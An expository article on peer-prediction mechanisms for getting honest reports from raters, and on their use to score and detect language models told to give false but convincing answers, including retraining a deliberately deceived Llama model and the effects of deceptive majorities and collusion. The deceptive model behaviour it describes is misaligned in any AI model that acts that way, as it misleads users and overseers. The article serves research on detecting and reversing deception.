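A designer can sometimes find workable figures by trial. In their paper on mechanisms with limited knowledge, Radanovic and Faltings start from a rule that pays raters for matching a peer's label, in inverse proportion to the label's assumed frequency. On the original review panel, where reviewers recognise 80% of sound proposals, honesty is an equilibrium if the assumed frequency of "good" is between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4, "good" pays so well that everyone reports it, and above 0.8 everyone reports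 "bad".

Radanovic and Faltings try several assumed frequencies on successive small groups. They increasingly favour the frequencies that produce the most disagreement, because honest raters disagree more than raters who all give the same answer. The expected number of dishonest reports then grows only with the logarithm of the number of raters. They prove that no label-only mechanism with such limited knowledge can achieve slower growth, but their proof assumes that all raters share one signal distribution and the same beliefs.

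### When impressions are finer than the labels

Designers can also be wrong about what kind of signals raters have. Most of the theory assumes that a rater who must answer "high" or "low" has only two possible impressions. Frongillo and Kash, with Mary Monroe, instead let an impression be any number, and raters say "high" if their number exceeds a threshold, which might be, for example, a teacher's announced standard for a pass.

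In their main example, an impression is the sum of an item's quality and the rater's own error, both of which follow a standard normal distribution. Suppose the designer pays raters for matching a peer's report and announces that impressions above 0.1 count as "high". A rater who knew only that her impression was "high" would expect her peer to agree with probability 0.64, so she would do best to report honestly. But a rater who knows that her impression is 0.11 puts the chance that her peer's is above the threshold at 0.48, so she says "low".

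As raters near the threshold switch to "low", the threshold they actually use rises, perhaps to 0.13 and then 0.16, until everyone says "low" about everything. If the designer announces a threshold below zero, raters drift towards always saying "high". Under the two-signal theory, honest reporting is an equilibrium for a range of thresholds, but in this example it is an equilibrium only at zero, and even a small departure from zero starts the drift.

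Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which subtracts a penalty for matching on different tasks, reverses the drift. From any finite starting point, raters move towards a threshold of zero, so they don't all end up giving the same answer. But the designer still can't choose the standard, because raters eventually label half of the items "high" whatever threshold she announces. Frongillo and Kash find the same single stable threshold for two more elaborate mechanisms, including Witkowski and Parkes's robust version of the Bayesian Truth Serum. More than one threshold can be stable if impressions form several well-separated clusters and so resemble the discrete signals of the original theory.

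### A limit on what labels can reveal

Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, prove that no mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium under the following conditions:

- Raters may have different signal distributions.
- Each rater may hold any private belief about the others' signal distributions.
- The designer doesn't know these beliefs.

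Suppose two raters label headlines "offensive" or "fine". Alice thinks other people share her taste, so when she finds a headline offensive, she expects 80% of them to say "offensive". Bob thinks other people have the opposite taste, so when he finds a headline fine, he also expects 80% of them to say "offensive". Since Alice and Bob expect the same reports from their peers, any payment based on those reports gives them the same expected reward for each label. If the payment makes Alice strictly prefer to say "offensive", Bob will also say "offensive", even though he finds the headline fine.

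The formal proposition refers to all mechanisms, but the paper's introduction limits the claim to mechanisms that ask only for labels and to questions with more than two possible answers. Agarwal and colleagues also treat it as a result about label-only mechanisms. With two answers, a designer can avoid the problem by also assuming, for example, that everyone is right more often than wrong, which excludes people like Bob.

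Radanovic and Faltings also consider weaker conditions. If raters share a signal distribution but hold different private beliefs, a mechanism that asks only for labels can make honesty a strict equilibrium. It needs at least twice as many other similar items as there are possible labels, so a five-star scale requires ten such items. If raters' signal distributions differ, the designer can ask for forecasts as well as labels and pay a bonus for consistency. A rater loses the bonus if she gives very different forecasts for two items with the same label. She would still lose nothing by swapping "good" and "bad" throughout, so honesty is an equilibrium but not a strict one.

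### Learning from many similar tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, allow raters to have different accuracies that the designer doesn't know. Under their 2013 payment for agreement beyond chance, if a share *h* of yes-or-no items have the true answer "yes" and two raters are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, the expected score per item works out as

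$$2h(1-h)(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

When *h* is one half, two raters who are right 55% of the time each score 0.005. This is small, but a rater would score 0 by always giving the same label and −0.005 by swapping her labels. Honest labelling therefore scores higher than either alternative, even at the level of accuracy that caused problems for the weather mechanism. Better raters also score higher without having to identify themselves. When matched with a peer who is right 60% of the time, a rater with 90% accuracy scores 0.08 and a rater with 55% accuracy scores 0.01.

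The designer must be able to assume that every rater who makes an effort is right more than half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest testing this on sample items before the job starts. Raters also must not be able to tell which items their peers will label less accurately than usual, because they could then make less effort on those items. Under these conditions, careful and honest labelling is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays the raters more.

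With three or more labels, paying only for exact matches can fail because different labels may be positively correlated. Suppose two people label photographs of faces as joyful, happy or sad. Each cell below shows how often the two raters see a particular pair of emotions in the same photograph, minus how often they would by chance.

| | Second rater sees joyful | Second rater sees happy | Second rater sees sad |
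|---|---|---|---|
| First rater sees joyful | 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01 | 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03 | 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04 |
| First rater sees happy | 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03 | 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 | 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07 |
| First rater sees sad | 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04 | 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07 | 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11 |

If the designer pays only for exact matches, an honest rater expects 0.16, the sum of the diagonal, but she expects 0.18 if she labels joyful faces "happy" while her peer reports honestly.

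*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* introduced the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which pays a reward when two raters' labels for the same item form a pair with a positive entry in this table. It subtracts the same reward when their labels for two different items form such a pair. Two honest raters now expect 0.22 each, the sum of all the positive entries. No other strategy can earn them more, because honest reporting already collects every positive entry and none of the negative ones. A rater who ignores the photographs expects zero.

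The mechanism is therefore *informed truthful*, meaning that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty and that raters who label without looking at the item always earn less. Other strategies can still tie with honesty. In the example, a rater who labels every joyful face "happy" still expects to earn 0.22, so an expert who can tell joy from happiness earns nothing extra for doing so.

The designer needs to know only which entries are positive. Getting a sign wrong lowers an honest rater's expected score by no more than the size of the entry, so mistakes about weak associations have little effect. If the designer knows the signs, the mechanism works with as few as two raters and three tasks. If she doesn't, she can estimate them from reports on many tasks.

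Correlated Agreement can also give a designer some control over the standard raters apply. Frongillo and Kash suggest asking for more labels than the designer needs and merging them afterwards. In their example with normally distributed impressions, the designer asks for four ordered labels and pays raters whose labels are the same or adjacent. The raters settle on thresholds of about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. By choosing which labels to merge into "high", the designer can apply a low, medium or high standard.

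### Grouping raters by how they label

If every rater has a different signal distribution, the designer needs a separate table for every pair of raters. A crowd of 269 people has 36,046 pairs, and most pairs will have labelled few of the same items. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the number of tables by grouping raters who label in similar ways. With 40 groups, the designer needs 820 tables, one for each pair of groups and one for the raters within each group.

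They illustrate the idea with three groups of student graders. One group grades accurately, another uses only the top and bottom grades, and a third gives good work low grades and bad work high grades. The designer might learn to reward an "A" from the second group when an accurate grader gives the same essay a "B".

1. Each rater labels several items, without knowing who else will label them.
2. The designer groups raters whose labels have similar statistical relations to other people's labels.
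3. For each pair of groups, the designer estimates which pairs of labels occur together more often than chance.
4. For each item to be scored, the designer picks a random peer who labelled it and makes a Correlated Agreement payment, using the table for the two raters' groups.

To form the groups, the designer compares each new rater with one member of every existing group, using a third rater who has labelled items in common with both. If the new rater's table with the third rater is close enough to the existing member's table, she joins that group. If she fits no group, she starts a new one. The designer can do this at the end of a term or labelling job, then calculate everyone's pay.

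The example below adapts one from Agarwal and colleagues, with names added for the four raters. The raters use two labels, so one number can describe each pair's table. That number is positive if the pair agrees more often than chance would predict.

| | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Ben | | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Cal | | | 0.15 |

Ann and Ben form one group and Cal and Dee the other. Across the groups, the average is −0.10, so the designer rewards raters for agreeing within a group and disagreeing across groups. Each rater's expected reward for honest labels is about 0.23 per item.

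### The approximate guarantee

Grouping introduces two kinds of error. The *clustering error*, ε₁, is the largest difference between any pair's true table and the table for their groups, summed over all cells. The *learning error*, ε₂, is the corresponding difference between the groups' true tables and the designer's estimates. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if everyone is honest, each rater's expected pay per item is at most ε₁ + ε₂ below what she could get under any other combination of strategies. Labelling without looking still earns zero, which is less than honest pay if the errors are small enough.

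The bound can be much larger than what a rater could actually gain by lying. In the four-rater example, each pair across the two groups differs from the average by 0.05 in each of four cells, so the clustering error is 0.2. The guarantee therefore only limits a rater's gain from lying to 0.2, which is nearly as much as she earns by reporting honestly. But she gains nothing by lying, because the payment depends only on the signs, and the groups' tables have the right sign for every pair.

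The number of tasks is a more serious obstacle. With *n* possible labels and a permitted estimation error of γ, each rater must label on the order of

$$\frac{n^2}{\gamma^2}$$

items in common with a reference rater, multiplied by a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. For γ equal to 0.05, this expression gives 1,600 items for two labels and 6,400 for four. These figures come from a worst-case bound, so they show how the requirement grows and aren't a practical budget. The total number of labels grows roughly in proportion to the number of raters, rather than to its square as it would if the designer had to study every pair.

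The designer also needs labels to estimate the tables between groups, and Agarwal and colleagues offer two methods. The first uses a single representative from each group and makes no assumption about how errors arise, but differences within groups put a lower limit on its error. The second uses Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, in which each item has a true answer and raters make independent errors. The designer can then pool labels from all of a group's members, who don't have to label the same items. With enough data, this method can make the learning error arbitrarily small, but the bound on the number of labels grows with the seventh power of *n*.

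### Labels from real crowds

Agarwal and colleagues measured the clustering error on eight sets of real labels. The smallest came from 10 people who assessed websites for copyright infringement, and the largest from 766 people who judged the relevance of search results. Other crowds identified dog breeds, facial expressions and ducks. The number of groups ranged from 5% to 15% of the number of raters.

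When the number of groups is 15% of the number of raters, the clustering error could let an average rater gain by lying, but the gain would be less than 20% of her expected honest pay and less than 5% of the maximum payment. For the 766 search raters, that is about 115 groups, with fewer than seven raters per group.

These results suggest that real raters are similar enough for grouping to work, but they don't test the whole mechanism. Agarwal and colleagues calculated each rater's pattern of errors from the known correct answers, which a designer who needs peer prediction doesn't have. They didn't measure the learning error, because the raters in these datasets had labelled too few items in common. The raters also weren't paid through this mechanism, so they had no reason to manipulate it.

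### Rare experts

The results are averages over raters, so they can hide poor incentives for a few experts. Suppose 100 people label photographs of waterbirds, half of which show ducks. Ninety-five of them rely on a misleading rule and are right only 40% of the time, while five experts are right 90% of the time. If the designer puts everyone in one group, the majority's weak agreement with one another determines the table, so the designer rewards matching labels. An expert can then expect to score −0.064 per photograph by labelling honestly and 0.064 by swapping every label.

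If the experts have their own group, the designer rewards them for agreeing with each other and for disagreeing with the majority. An expert's expected pay for honesty rises to 0.090, and the majority still earn more by labelling honestly than at random. But the designer needs enough labels from the experts to form this group, and they may have time for only a few photographs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that designers could also group people by observable characteristics such as reputation scores, which might reduce the number of labels needed.

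Even with the raters grouped correctly, the designer doesn't know which group is right. The labels would look the same if the 95 people were right 60% of the time and the other five were right 10% of the time. The mechanism rewards informative labels, so a rater who is always wrong earns as much as one who is always right. To turn the labels into answers, the designer needs other evidence, such as a few photographs that an ornithologist has checked.

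Grouping also doesn't help an expert who usually agrees with the crowd but occasionally notices something others miss. The expert on the review panel who finds a hidden flaw still expects her peers to say "good" with probability 0.8, compared with about two-thirds for proposals in general. If she is paid for agreement beyond chance, she expects about 0.13 for reporting "good" and −0.13 for reporting "bad". The designer's table describes how her judgements usually relate to those of her peers, so it can't show that this proposal is an exception.

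### Tasks that differ

Agarwal and colleagues assume that tasks look alike before raters examine them. Suppose instead that the bird photographs come from two lakes. At one lake 90% of the birds are ducks, and at the other 10% are. If the designer calculates chance agreement across both lakes, raters who are right 90% of the time earn an average of 0.32 per photograph by labelling honestly. They earn 0.50 if they all write "duck" for the first lake and "other" for the second without looking at the birds.

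The designer can prevent this by computing chance agreement separately for each lake. Labelling by lake then earns zero, and honest labelling earns about 0.115. But the designer must know which differences matter, and each division leaves less data for estimating the tables. A rater's accuracy may also vary between subjects, so the same group may not suit her for every task. Agarwal and colleagues point to separate work on varied tasks with similar raters, and suggest combining the two approaches in future research.

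### Raters who know that their labels determine the groups

A strategic rater might change her labels to join a better-paid group or to influence the scoring tables. Agarwal and colleagues prove that even if raters could choose the tables themselves, they could gain at most ε₁ + ε₂ over honest labelling. As with Correlated Agreement, this is because scoring honest labels with the correct tables already rewards every positive association between the raters' signals, and manipulation can't create new ones.

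This protection depends on raters not knowing who their peers will be when they choose a strategy. If people of one type knew they would mostly be compared with people of another type, they could agree on a more profitable plan. The designer can make this harder by assigning items at random and removing identifying details.

The proof also assumes that a rater's labels depend only on her signals. Raters could agree to label by a superficial feature, as essay graders can, and Frongillo and Kash write that such behaviour seems impossible to rule out completely. The guarantee allows ties, so a whole group could swap its labels without losing pay. The designer would estimate the swapped relation and reward labels that fit it.

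### Scoring forecasts against corrected answers

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) rewards raters for the estimated accuracy of their reports instead of the association between their reports and their peers'. Raters state the probability that the answer to each question is "yes". The designer uses a peer's report to construct a reference answer, estimates how often such answers are wrong, and corrects the score for those errors.

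Suppose the reference answers are right 70% of the time, whether the truth is "yes" or "no". With the squared-error score, a forecast of 0.9 for "yes" would score 0.99 if the truth were "yes" and 0.19 if it were "no". The corrected score is 1.59 when the reference answer is "yes" and −0.41 when it is "no". If the truth is "yes", the average corrected score is 0.7 × 1.59 − 0.3 × 0.41, or 0.99, which is what the forecaster would have got if the designer had known the answer.

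Raters can have different signal distributions, and the designer doesn't need to know them. She needs many similar questions, and she needs to know whether more than half of the true answers are "yes". In cases like the bird photographs, this can settle who is right. If she knows that most of the birds are ducks, she can reject the explanation under which most are not. The method can't settle the original example, because exactly half of the birds are ducks.

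With enough questions and raters, honesty is a rater's best strategy whatever the others do, provided that each person uses the same strategy on every question. On 14 sets of human forecasts, Liu and colleagues found that their scores reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than those of other peer-prediction methods. But their method requires raters' signals to be independent given the truth. If forecasters share mistakes, the reference answers will seem more reliable than they are, and the correction will be too small. Agarwal and colleagues' mechanism doesn't require this independence in the version without the Dawid–Skene model.

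## Language models scored by how well their answers help a weaker model predict

A scoring table built from past labels can't show that a particular item is an exception, but someone who reads the item may notice. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, therefore ask a participant to make the forecasts. In one example, a reviewer likes a paper but knows that its topic is unpopular. A table based on papers about all topics would mispredict her rating, but a person who has seen the paper can allow for the topic.

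Qiu and colleagues have a language model make the forecasts, which they use to score the answers of other language models. The forecasting model can be far smaller than the models it helps to score. This would be useful if AI systems became too capable for people or trusted models to check their work directly.

### Source, target and predictor

Suppose Bob and Carol mark the same essay and Alice makes the forecasts. In their mechanism, Schoenebeck and Yu call Alice the "expert", but she doesn't have to know more than the others, so "predictor" is a clearer name.

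1. Bob and Carol each submit a mark.
2. The designer randomly makes one of them the *source* and the other the *target*.
3. Alice gives a probability for each mark that the target might have submitted.
4. Alice sees the source's mark and gives her probabilities again.
5. The designer scores both forecasts against the target's actual mark, using the logarithmic rule.

Alice receives the sum of the two scores, so she does best by stating her true beliefs. The source receives the score of the improved forecast minus three times the score of the initial one. The source can influence only the improved forecast, and an honest mark improves it most. The target receives nothing, but Bob and Carol don't know their roles when they submit their marks, so both have a reason to be honest.

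The factor of three makes the payments add up to twice the improvement in Alice's score. On average, this improvement equals the mutual information between the two marks, given what Alice already knows. Garbling a mark can only reduce this information, so the group as a whole earns more from honesty than from any other equilibrium, except those in which people consistently relabel the marks.

The mechanism needs only three people and one question. Their signal distributions can differ, and the designer doesn't have to know them. But Alice, Bob and Carol must have a common prior, including the probabilities that connect one person's signal with another's. Different signals from the source must also lead Alice to different forecasts, for at least some of the signals she might receive herself.

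Schoenebeck and Yu also describe a version, of which the Bayesian Truth Serum is a special case, that pays the target when the source's mark makes the target's mark easier to predict. This version works with the logarithmic rule but not with every proper scoring rule. In their counterexample with a squared-error rule, a target who misreports one of three signals has an expected payment of 0.099, compared with 0.088 for an honest target. They suggest that paying the target may be more robust if a machine-learning program replaces Alice. Qiu and colleagues replace her with a program but pay the source.

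### How the score works

Qiu and colleagues call the models that answer questions participants. Every participant takes a turn as the source, with each of the others as the target. If $A_s$ is the source's answer, $A_t$ the target's answer and $P_j$ the probability given by predictor *j*, the source's score is

$$S_s=\sum_{t\neq s}\sum_j\left[\log P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)\right].$$

The score is positive if the predictor gives the target's answer a higher probability after reading the source's answer. The algorithm as printed also pairs each answer with itself, which would favour unusual answers, but the proofs and a variant in the appendix omit those pairs.

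A language model gives a probability to each successive piece of a text, so software can calculate the probability of any complete answer. The predictor's prompt contains three earlier questions, each with an answer from the source and one from the target, followed by the new question and the source's answer to it. The prompt presents the source and target as students called Alice and Bob who work independently. The software calculates the probability that the predictor gives to the target's exact words, so the predictor doesn't need to write a prediction. The software then repeats the calculation without any of the source's answers and takes the difference between the two results.

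For example, suppose four models must say whether 1,001 is prime. It isn't, because it equals 7 × 11 × 13. Three models honestly answer "not prime", and one instructed to deceive answers "prime". The predictor can't factor the number, so it gives each answer a probability of 50%. After reading one participant's answer, it gives an 80% probability that another participant answered the same.

A source scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if its answer matches the target's, and ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, if it differs. Each honest model matches two others and differs from one, for a total of 0.02. The deceptive model differs from all three, for a total of −2.75. The algorithm ranks it last, even though the predictor can't solve the problem.

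Real answers are much longer, typically 300 to 1,000 words in the experiments, and include the model's reasoning. The reasoning affects the score more than the final answer does because it makes up most of the text. Qiu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the method then assesses reasoning as well as conclusions. But a source can also help the predictor by using the same layout or stock phrases as the target. These are superficial features, like the grammar and length of an essay, and the score doesn't separate them from the substance.

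### What the predictor has to know

The paper's first theorem assumes that all participants and predictors share a prior. Honest answers and honest forecasts then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher expected score. The proof extends the earlier mutual-information argument from three people to any number of participants.

The theorem states that every agent gets the highest expected payoff, but the proof covers only participants. A predictor's reward is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual answers, so it can't exceed zero. If every participant always gives the same answer, the predictor can forecast it with certainty and get zero, which is more than it could expect from honest participants who sometimes disagree. A predictor trained on this reward would therefore benefit from uninformative participants. The experiments didn't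 train predictors this way, and Qiu and colleagues argue that such training was unnecessary because weaker models tend not to be deceptive.

The designer can run the algorithm without knowing the prior, but the predictor's forecasts then have to reflect how the participants' answers are related. In the prime-number example, suppose honest models really agree on 80% of such questions and give each answer equally often. The table shows a source's expected score for each target if the other participants are honest. "Can't tell" stands for an answer that leaves the predictor's forecast at 50%.

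| Probability the predictor gives to a match | Honest answer | False answer | "Can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 80% (correct) | 0.19 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.24 | −2.99 | 0 |

A predictor can therefore be quite inaccurate without making lies score higher than truthful answers, as long as it identifies which answers tend to occur together. This may be why a very small model is sufficient. But an overconfident predictor penalises honest disagreement so heavily that a participant scores higher by giving an uninformative answer.

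The second theorem drops the assumption of a shared prior, which Qiu and colleagues call the biggest barrier to practical use. It assumes instead that the priors of participants and predictors all come from the same population of possible priors. With enough participants and predictors, individual differences roughly average out, and a lie aimed at one agent's beliefs no longer helps the liar. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which a participant can gain at most a tolerance ε by lying.

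The number of participants and the number of predictors must each be at least

$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\ln\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $I_0$ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be associated with another's, and $L_0$ limits how far two agents can disagree about the probability of an answer. $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If $I_0$ and $L_0$ add up to 2, the tolerance is 0.1, there are four possible answers and δ is 0.05, the formula gives 320 × ln 100, or about 1,470 participants and as many predictors. The algorithm would then have to evaluate roughly 3.2 billion combinations of source, target and predictor for each question.

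The main training experiment used four participants and one predictor, or 12 combinations. It also used free-form answers, so the number of possible answers was enormous. If an answer can be any string of fewer than 1,024 ASCII characters, which is one of the paper's examples, the theorem requires about 1.6 million participants with the same constants. The proof also has ε² in a term where the theorem has ε. If ε² is right throughout, the requirement for four possible answers rises to about 18,000 participants.

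These numbers are sufficient even in the worst case, so a much smaller group may work. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the experiments. Their predictors also weren't drawn from the same population as their participants, since the researchers deliberately chose much weaker models. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. The designer therefore still needs some ground truth, and has to assume that models behave similarly on questions nobody can check.

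### Undoing deceptive training

The training experiment tested whether peer-prediction scores could make a deceptive model truthful again. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The researchers instructed one copy to give false but convincing answers. The only predictor was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each participant.

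The 37,079 questions came from existing tests and covered 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They trained a Llama model first on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. This second step used direct preference optimization, which makes the high-scoring answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

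Llama's accuracy was 50.80% before the deceptive training. The paper's chart shows three more pairs of values, apparently the results of peer-prediction training after different amounts of deceptive training.

| Accuracy after deceptive training | Accuracy after peer-prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

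The paper describes this as recovering most of the loss, though on these figures it was only a little over half.

For comparison, the researchers had a model rate each answer from 1 to 10 and used these ratings to choose the pairs. They tried SmolLM-135M and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B as judges. Training on peer-prediction scores led to higher accuracy than training on either judge's ratings, even though Mistral-7B is about 50 times the size of the predictor. The chart doesn't give exact accuracies for training on the judges' ratings.

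The set-up favoured peer prediction because three of the four participants were honest copies of a single model, so their answers had a lot in common and the deceptive copy stood out. The preferred answers in the training pairs would mostly have come from the honest copies, so the damaged model could recover by learning to answer as the original Llama did. It would have been useful to train another model on pairs in which the researchers preferred honest answers to deceptive ones. Comparing the two models would show how much of the remaining loss came from errors in the scores and how much from the training method.

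When the researchers gave the same training to a Llama model that had not been made deceptive, its accuracy hardly changed. The experiment is good evidence that the scores can be used to detect and reverse deception that was deliberately induced in a model, but it provides no evidence that they can be used to teach a model to answer questions that it and its copies usually get wrong.

No independent replication seems to have appeared, but other researchers have developed related training methods. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies peer prediction to models that train themselves. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum as a reward to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear. The paper proves that accurately forecasting the other responses earns the highest expected reward in any group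 of two or more, even if some of those responses always give one fixed answer.

### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

Qiu and colleagues also tested the scores as a way to evaluate models that hadn't trained on them. They compared Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using Mistral-7B as the predictor. The larger models tended to score higher across the 85 subjects.

The scores tracked accuracy better in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where the correlation was 0.66, than in other subjects, where it was 0.33. The correlation reached 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology but was close to zero in the humanities. For general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The method generally worked better on questions that need reasoning than on those that need recall. Using it to rank models on factual knowledge could therefore put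 them in the wrong order.

In each series of deception tests, the participants were copies of the same model that differed only in their instructions. These models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion. To measure how well the scores revealed honesty, the researchers used logistic regression to convert each score into a probability that the answer was honest, then calculated the average logarithmic penalty for these probabilities. A lower penalty is better, and guessing 50% every time gives ln 2, or about 0.69.

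Peer prediction became better at revealing deception as the predictor became smaller relative to the participants, and it still worked well when the participants were more than 100 times the predictor's size. Judges became worse as they got smaller relative to the participants, and did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. A peer-prediction score from the 135-million-parameter model was more informative than a score from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

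Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the answer alone gains little from the informant. For example, suppose a capable predictor already gives "not prime" a probability of 95%. An honest source raises this to 97% and a deceptive one lowers it to 90%. Their scores are 0.02 and −0.05, which differ by less than 0.1, compared with 1.39 for the weak predictor in the earlier example.

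The explanation fits the results, but it also implies that a predictor must be weak enough to need help and capable enough to use it. A model that couldn't connect the source's answer with the target's would give both sources a score of zero. The smallest model in these experiments could still make the connection, but the participants wrote ordinary explanations of school and university questions. Nobody knows how small a predictor could be and still work if the answers were proofs or computer programs that few people understood.

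Judges in this size range were also a weak baseline. A 360-million-parameter judge gave both honest and deceptive answers average marks of roughly 9 to 10 out of 10 in every subject. The comparison shows that small models are poor judges, but a designer who has a strong and trusted judge might still prefer to use it. Peer prediction also takes more computing time. Qiu and colleagues estimate that testing two 8-billion-parameter models on their questions takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a judge to evaluate a single model.

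Most of the deceptive models lied because the researchers told them to. The researchers also tested MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people during training on human feedback. They combined it with models from other families and again found that weaker predictors worked better. This makes it less likely that the scores only pick up the wording of a particular instruction. However, all the models tested are much less capable than the best models of 2026, so the method can supervise frontier systems only if the trend holds well beyond the tested range.

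### When deceptive models are the majority

In the prime-number example, the deceptive model gets a low score because the other three are honest. If several models are deceptive and give the same false answer, the scores depend on whether they outnumber the honest ones.

| Deceptive models out of four | Score of each honest model | Score of each deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −2.75 |
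| 2 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| 3 | −2.75 | 0.02 |

Qiu and colleagues found a similar reversal with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and Mistral-7B as the predictor. Deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when one of the four was deceptive, but higher when two or three were.

A smaller predictor, SmolLM-360M, did better. Honest participants still had the advantage when two of the four were deceptive, but results varied when three were. The researchers also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received if it alone had switched to deception. With the small predictor, honesty scored higher in this comparison even when the other three participants were deceptive.

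Such a result is impossible in the prime-number example, where a lone honest model would gain by joining the liars. The cases probably differ because three models that each invent a wrong free-form answer may give three different ones, and an honest explanation might help the predictor as much as another invented answer would.

The comparison for a single participant matters for incentives because it shows whether a model could raise its own score by lying. But it only partly answers the objection about majorities. Ranking models requires comparing different participants, as the researchers also had to do when they chose their training pairs. If most participants had been deceptive, those pairs could have taught the model to prefer false answers. A designer who wants to rank models therefore needs reason to think that most participants are honest, or that a particular predictor will work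 even if they aren't.

### Knowledge that only one model has

The method is meant to reward knowledge as well as honesty. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can help the predictor anticipate the mistakes of a less-informed target, but not the other way around. The coin puzzle, in which 30% of people correctly answer 4 and 70% answer 3, shows when this works.

If the predictor's probabilities match the beliefs of the people in that example, it gives "4" a probability of about 12% before it reads any answer, 25% after reading "4", and 10% after reading "3". When 30% of the targets answer 4, a source that answers 4 scores 0.11 on average, and one that answers 3 scores −0.03. The minority answer scores higher for much the same reason that it wins under the surprisingly popular rule.

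Now suppose that the predictor has no information about the trap and treats answers as it did in the prime-number example. A source that answers 4 scores −0.50, because most targets answer 3, and a source that answers 3 scores 0.05. The method therefore rewards the better-informed model only if the predictor treats a surprising answer as a possible sign of understanding. An explanation of the trap in the source's answer might lead the predictor to do this, but a weak predictor might not follow the explanation.

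Even with a perfect predictor, a model earns no reward for reporting a discovery if the other answers don't vary at all with what it has discovered. For example, a model that alone finds an error in a long proof may gain nothing by mentioning it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their slides and propose using a large and varied group of participants, possibly including people, so that no model can be sure it is the only one to know something. But a model with good reason to think its discovery is unique would still have no incentive to report it. In the slides, Qiu says he isn't satisfied with this remedy and considers it more a heuristic than a robust solution.

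Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, instead compares a model with repeated runs of itself. He points out that two answers generally share less information with each other than either contains about the task. Suppose a task is equally likely to be either of two kinds, and each run identifies the kind correctly 90% of the time. One answer then contains 0.37 nats of information about the task, but answers from two independent runs share only 0.22 nats.

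Robertson's method measures the larger quantity by counting runs. The designer records one answer and then reruns the model on the same task until the answer recurs. She also runs it on randomly chosen new tasks until the same answer appears. An informative answer recurs quickly on its own task and slowly on others. If it took *a* runs on the same task and *b* runs on new tasks, the payment is

$$H_{b-1}-H_{a-1},$$

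where $H_m$ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m* and $H_0$ is zero. Suppose that a model gives an answer 90% of the time on this task and 50% of the time across all tasks. The expected payment for that answer is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. The average over all answers equals the information that an answer contains about the task.

This method needs no second model, so it can reward information that only one model has. A second program, the critic, decides which answers count as the same and is rewarded for keeping the differences that matter. The number of runs is unpredictable and has no upper limit. The more important problem is that information about the task needn't be true. A model that gives a stable wrong answer to each question can score as well as one that is always right, provided its wrong answers differ from question to question.

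### Errors that models share

Peer prediction has the same difficulty when participants share mistakes. The undamaged Llama answered only about half of the questions correctly, and copies of a model often make the same mistakes. If three honest copies give the same wrong answer and the deceptive copy happens to give the right one, the algorithm scores the wrong answer higher.

This is consistent with the first theorem, which guarantees only that models will report what the paper calls their personal answers, and these can be honest but wrong. The deception experiments measured whether the scores identified models with honest instructions, so a high result means that a designer can detect lying, but not that she can find the truth when every model is mistaken.

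Qiu and colleagues tested groups that mixed Mistral, Llama and Google's Gemma models, and the weaker predictors were again more effective. Models from different developers should share fewer errors than copies of the same model, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that they can give correlated answers even to meaningless questions. Using a larger group reduces the effect of independent mistakes but not of shared ones.

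Predictors may also share weaknesses. Qiu and colleagues combined up to six of them and found that larger groups tended to predict honesty better than their best member, as long as the smaller predictors got more weight. The average gain in R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, was at most a few hundredths.

### Collusion

The theorems cover the case where one participant changes its strategy alone, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an unsolved problem. They describe their tests with several deceptive participants as initial results on it, but the deceptive models in those tests were told only to give convincing false answers and didn't coordinate on the same ones.

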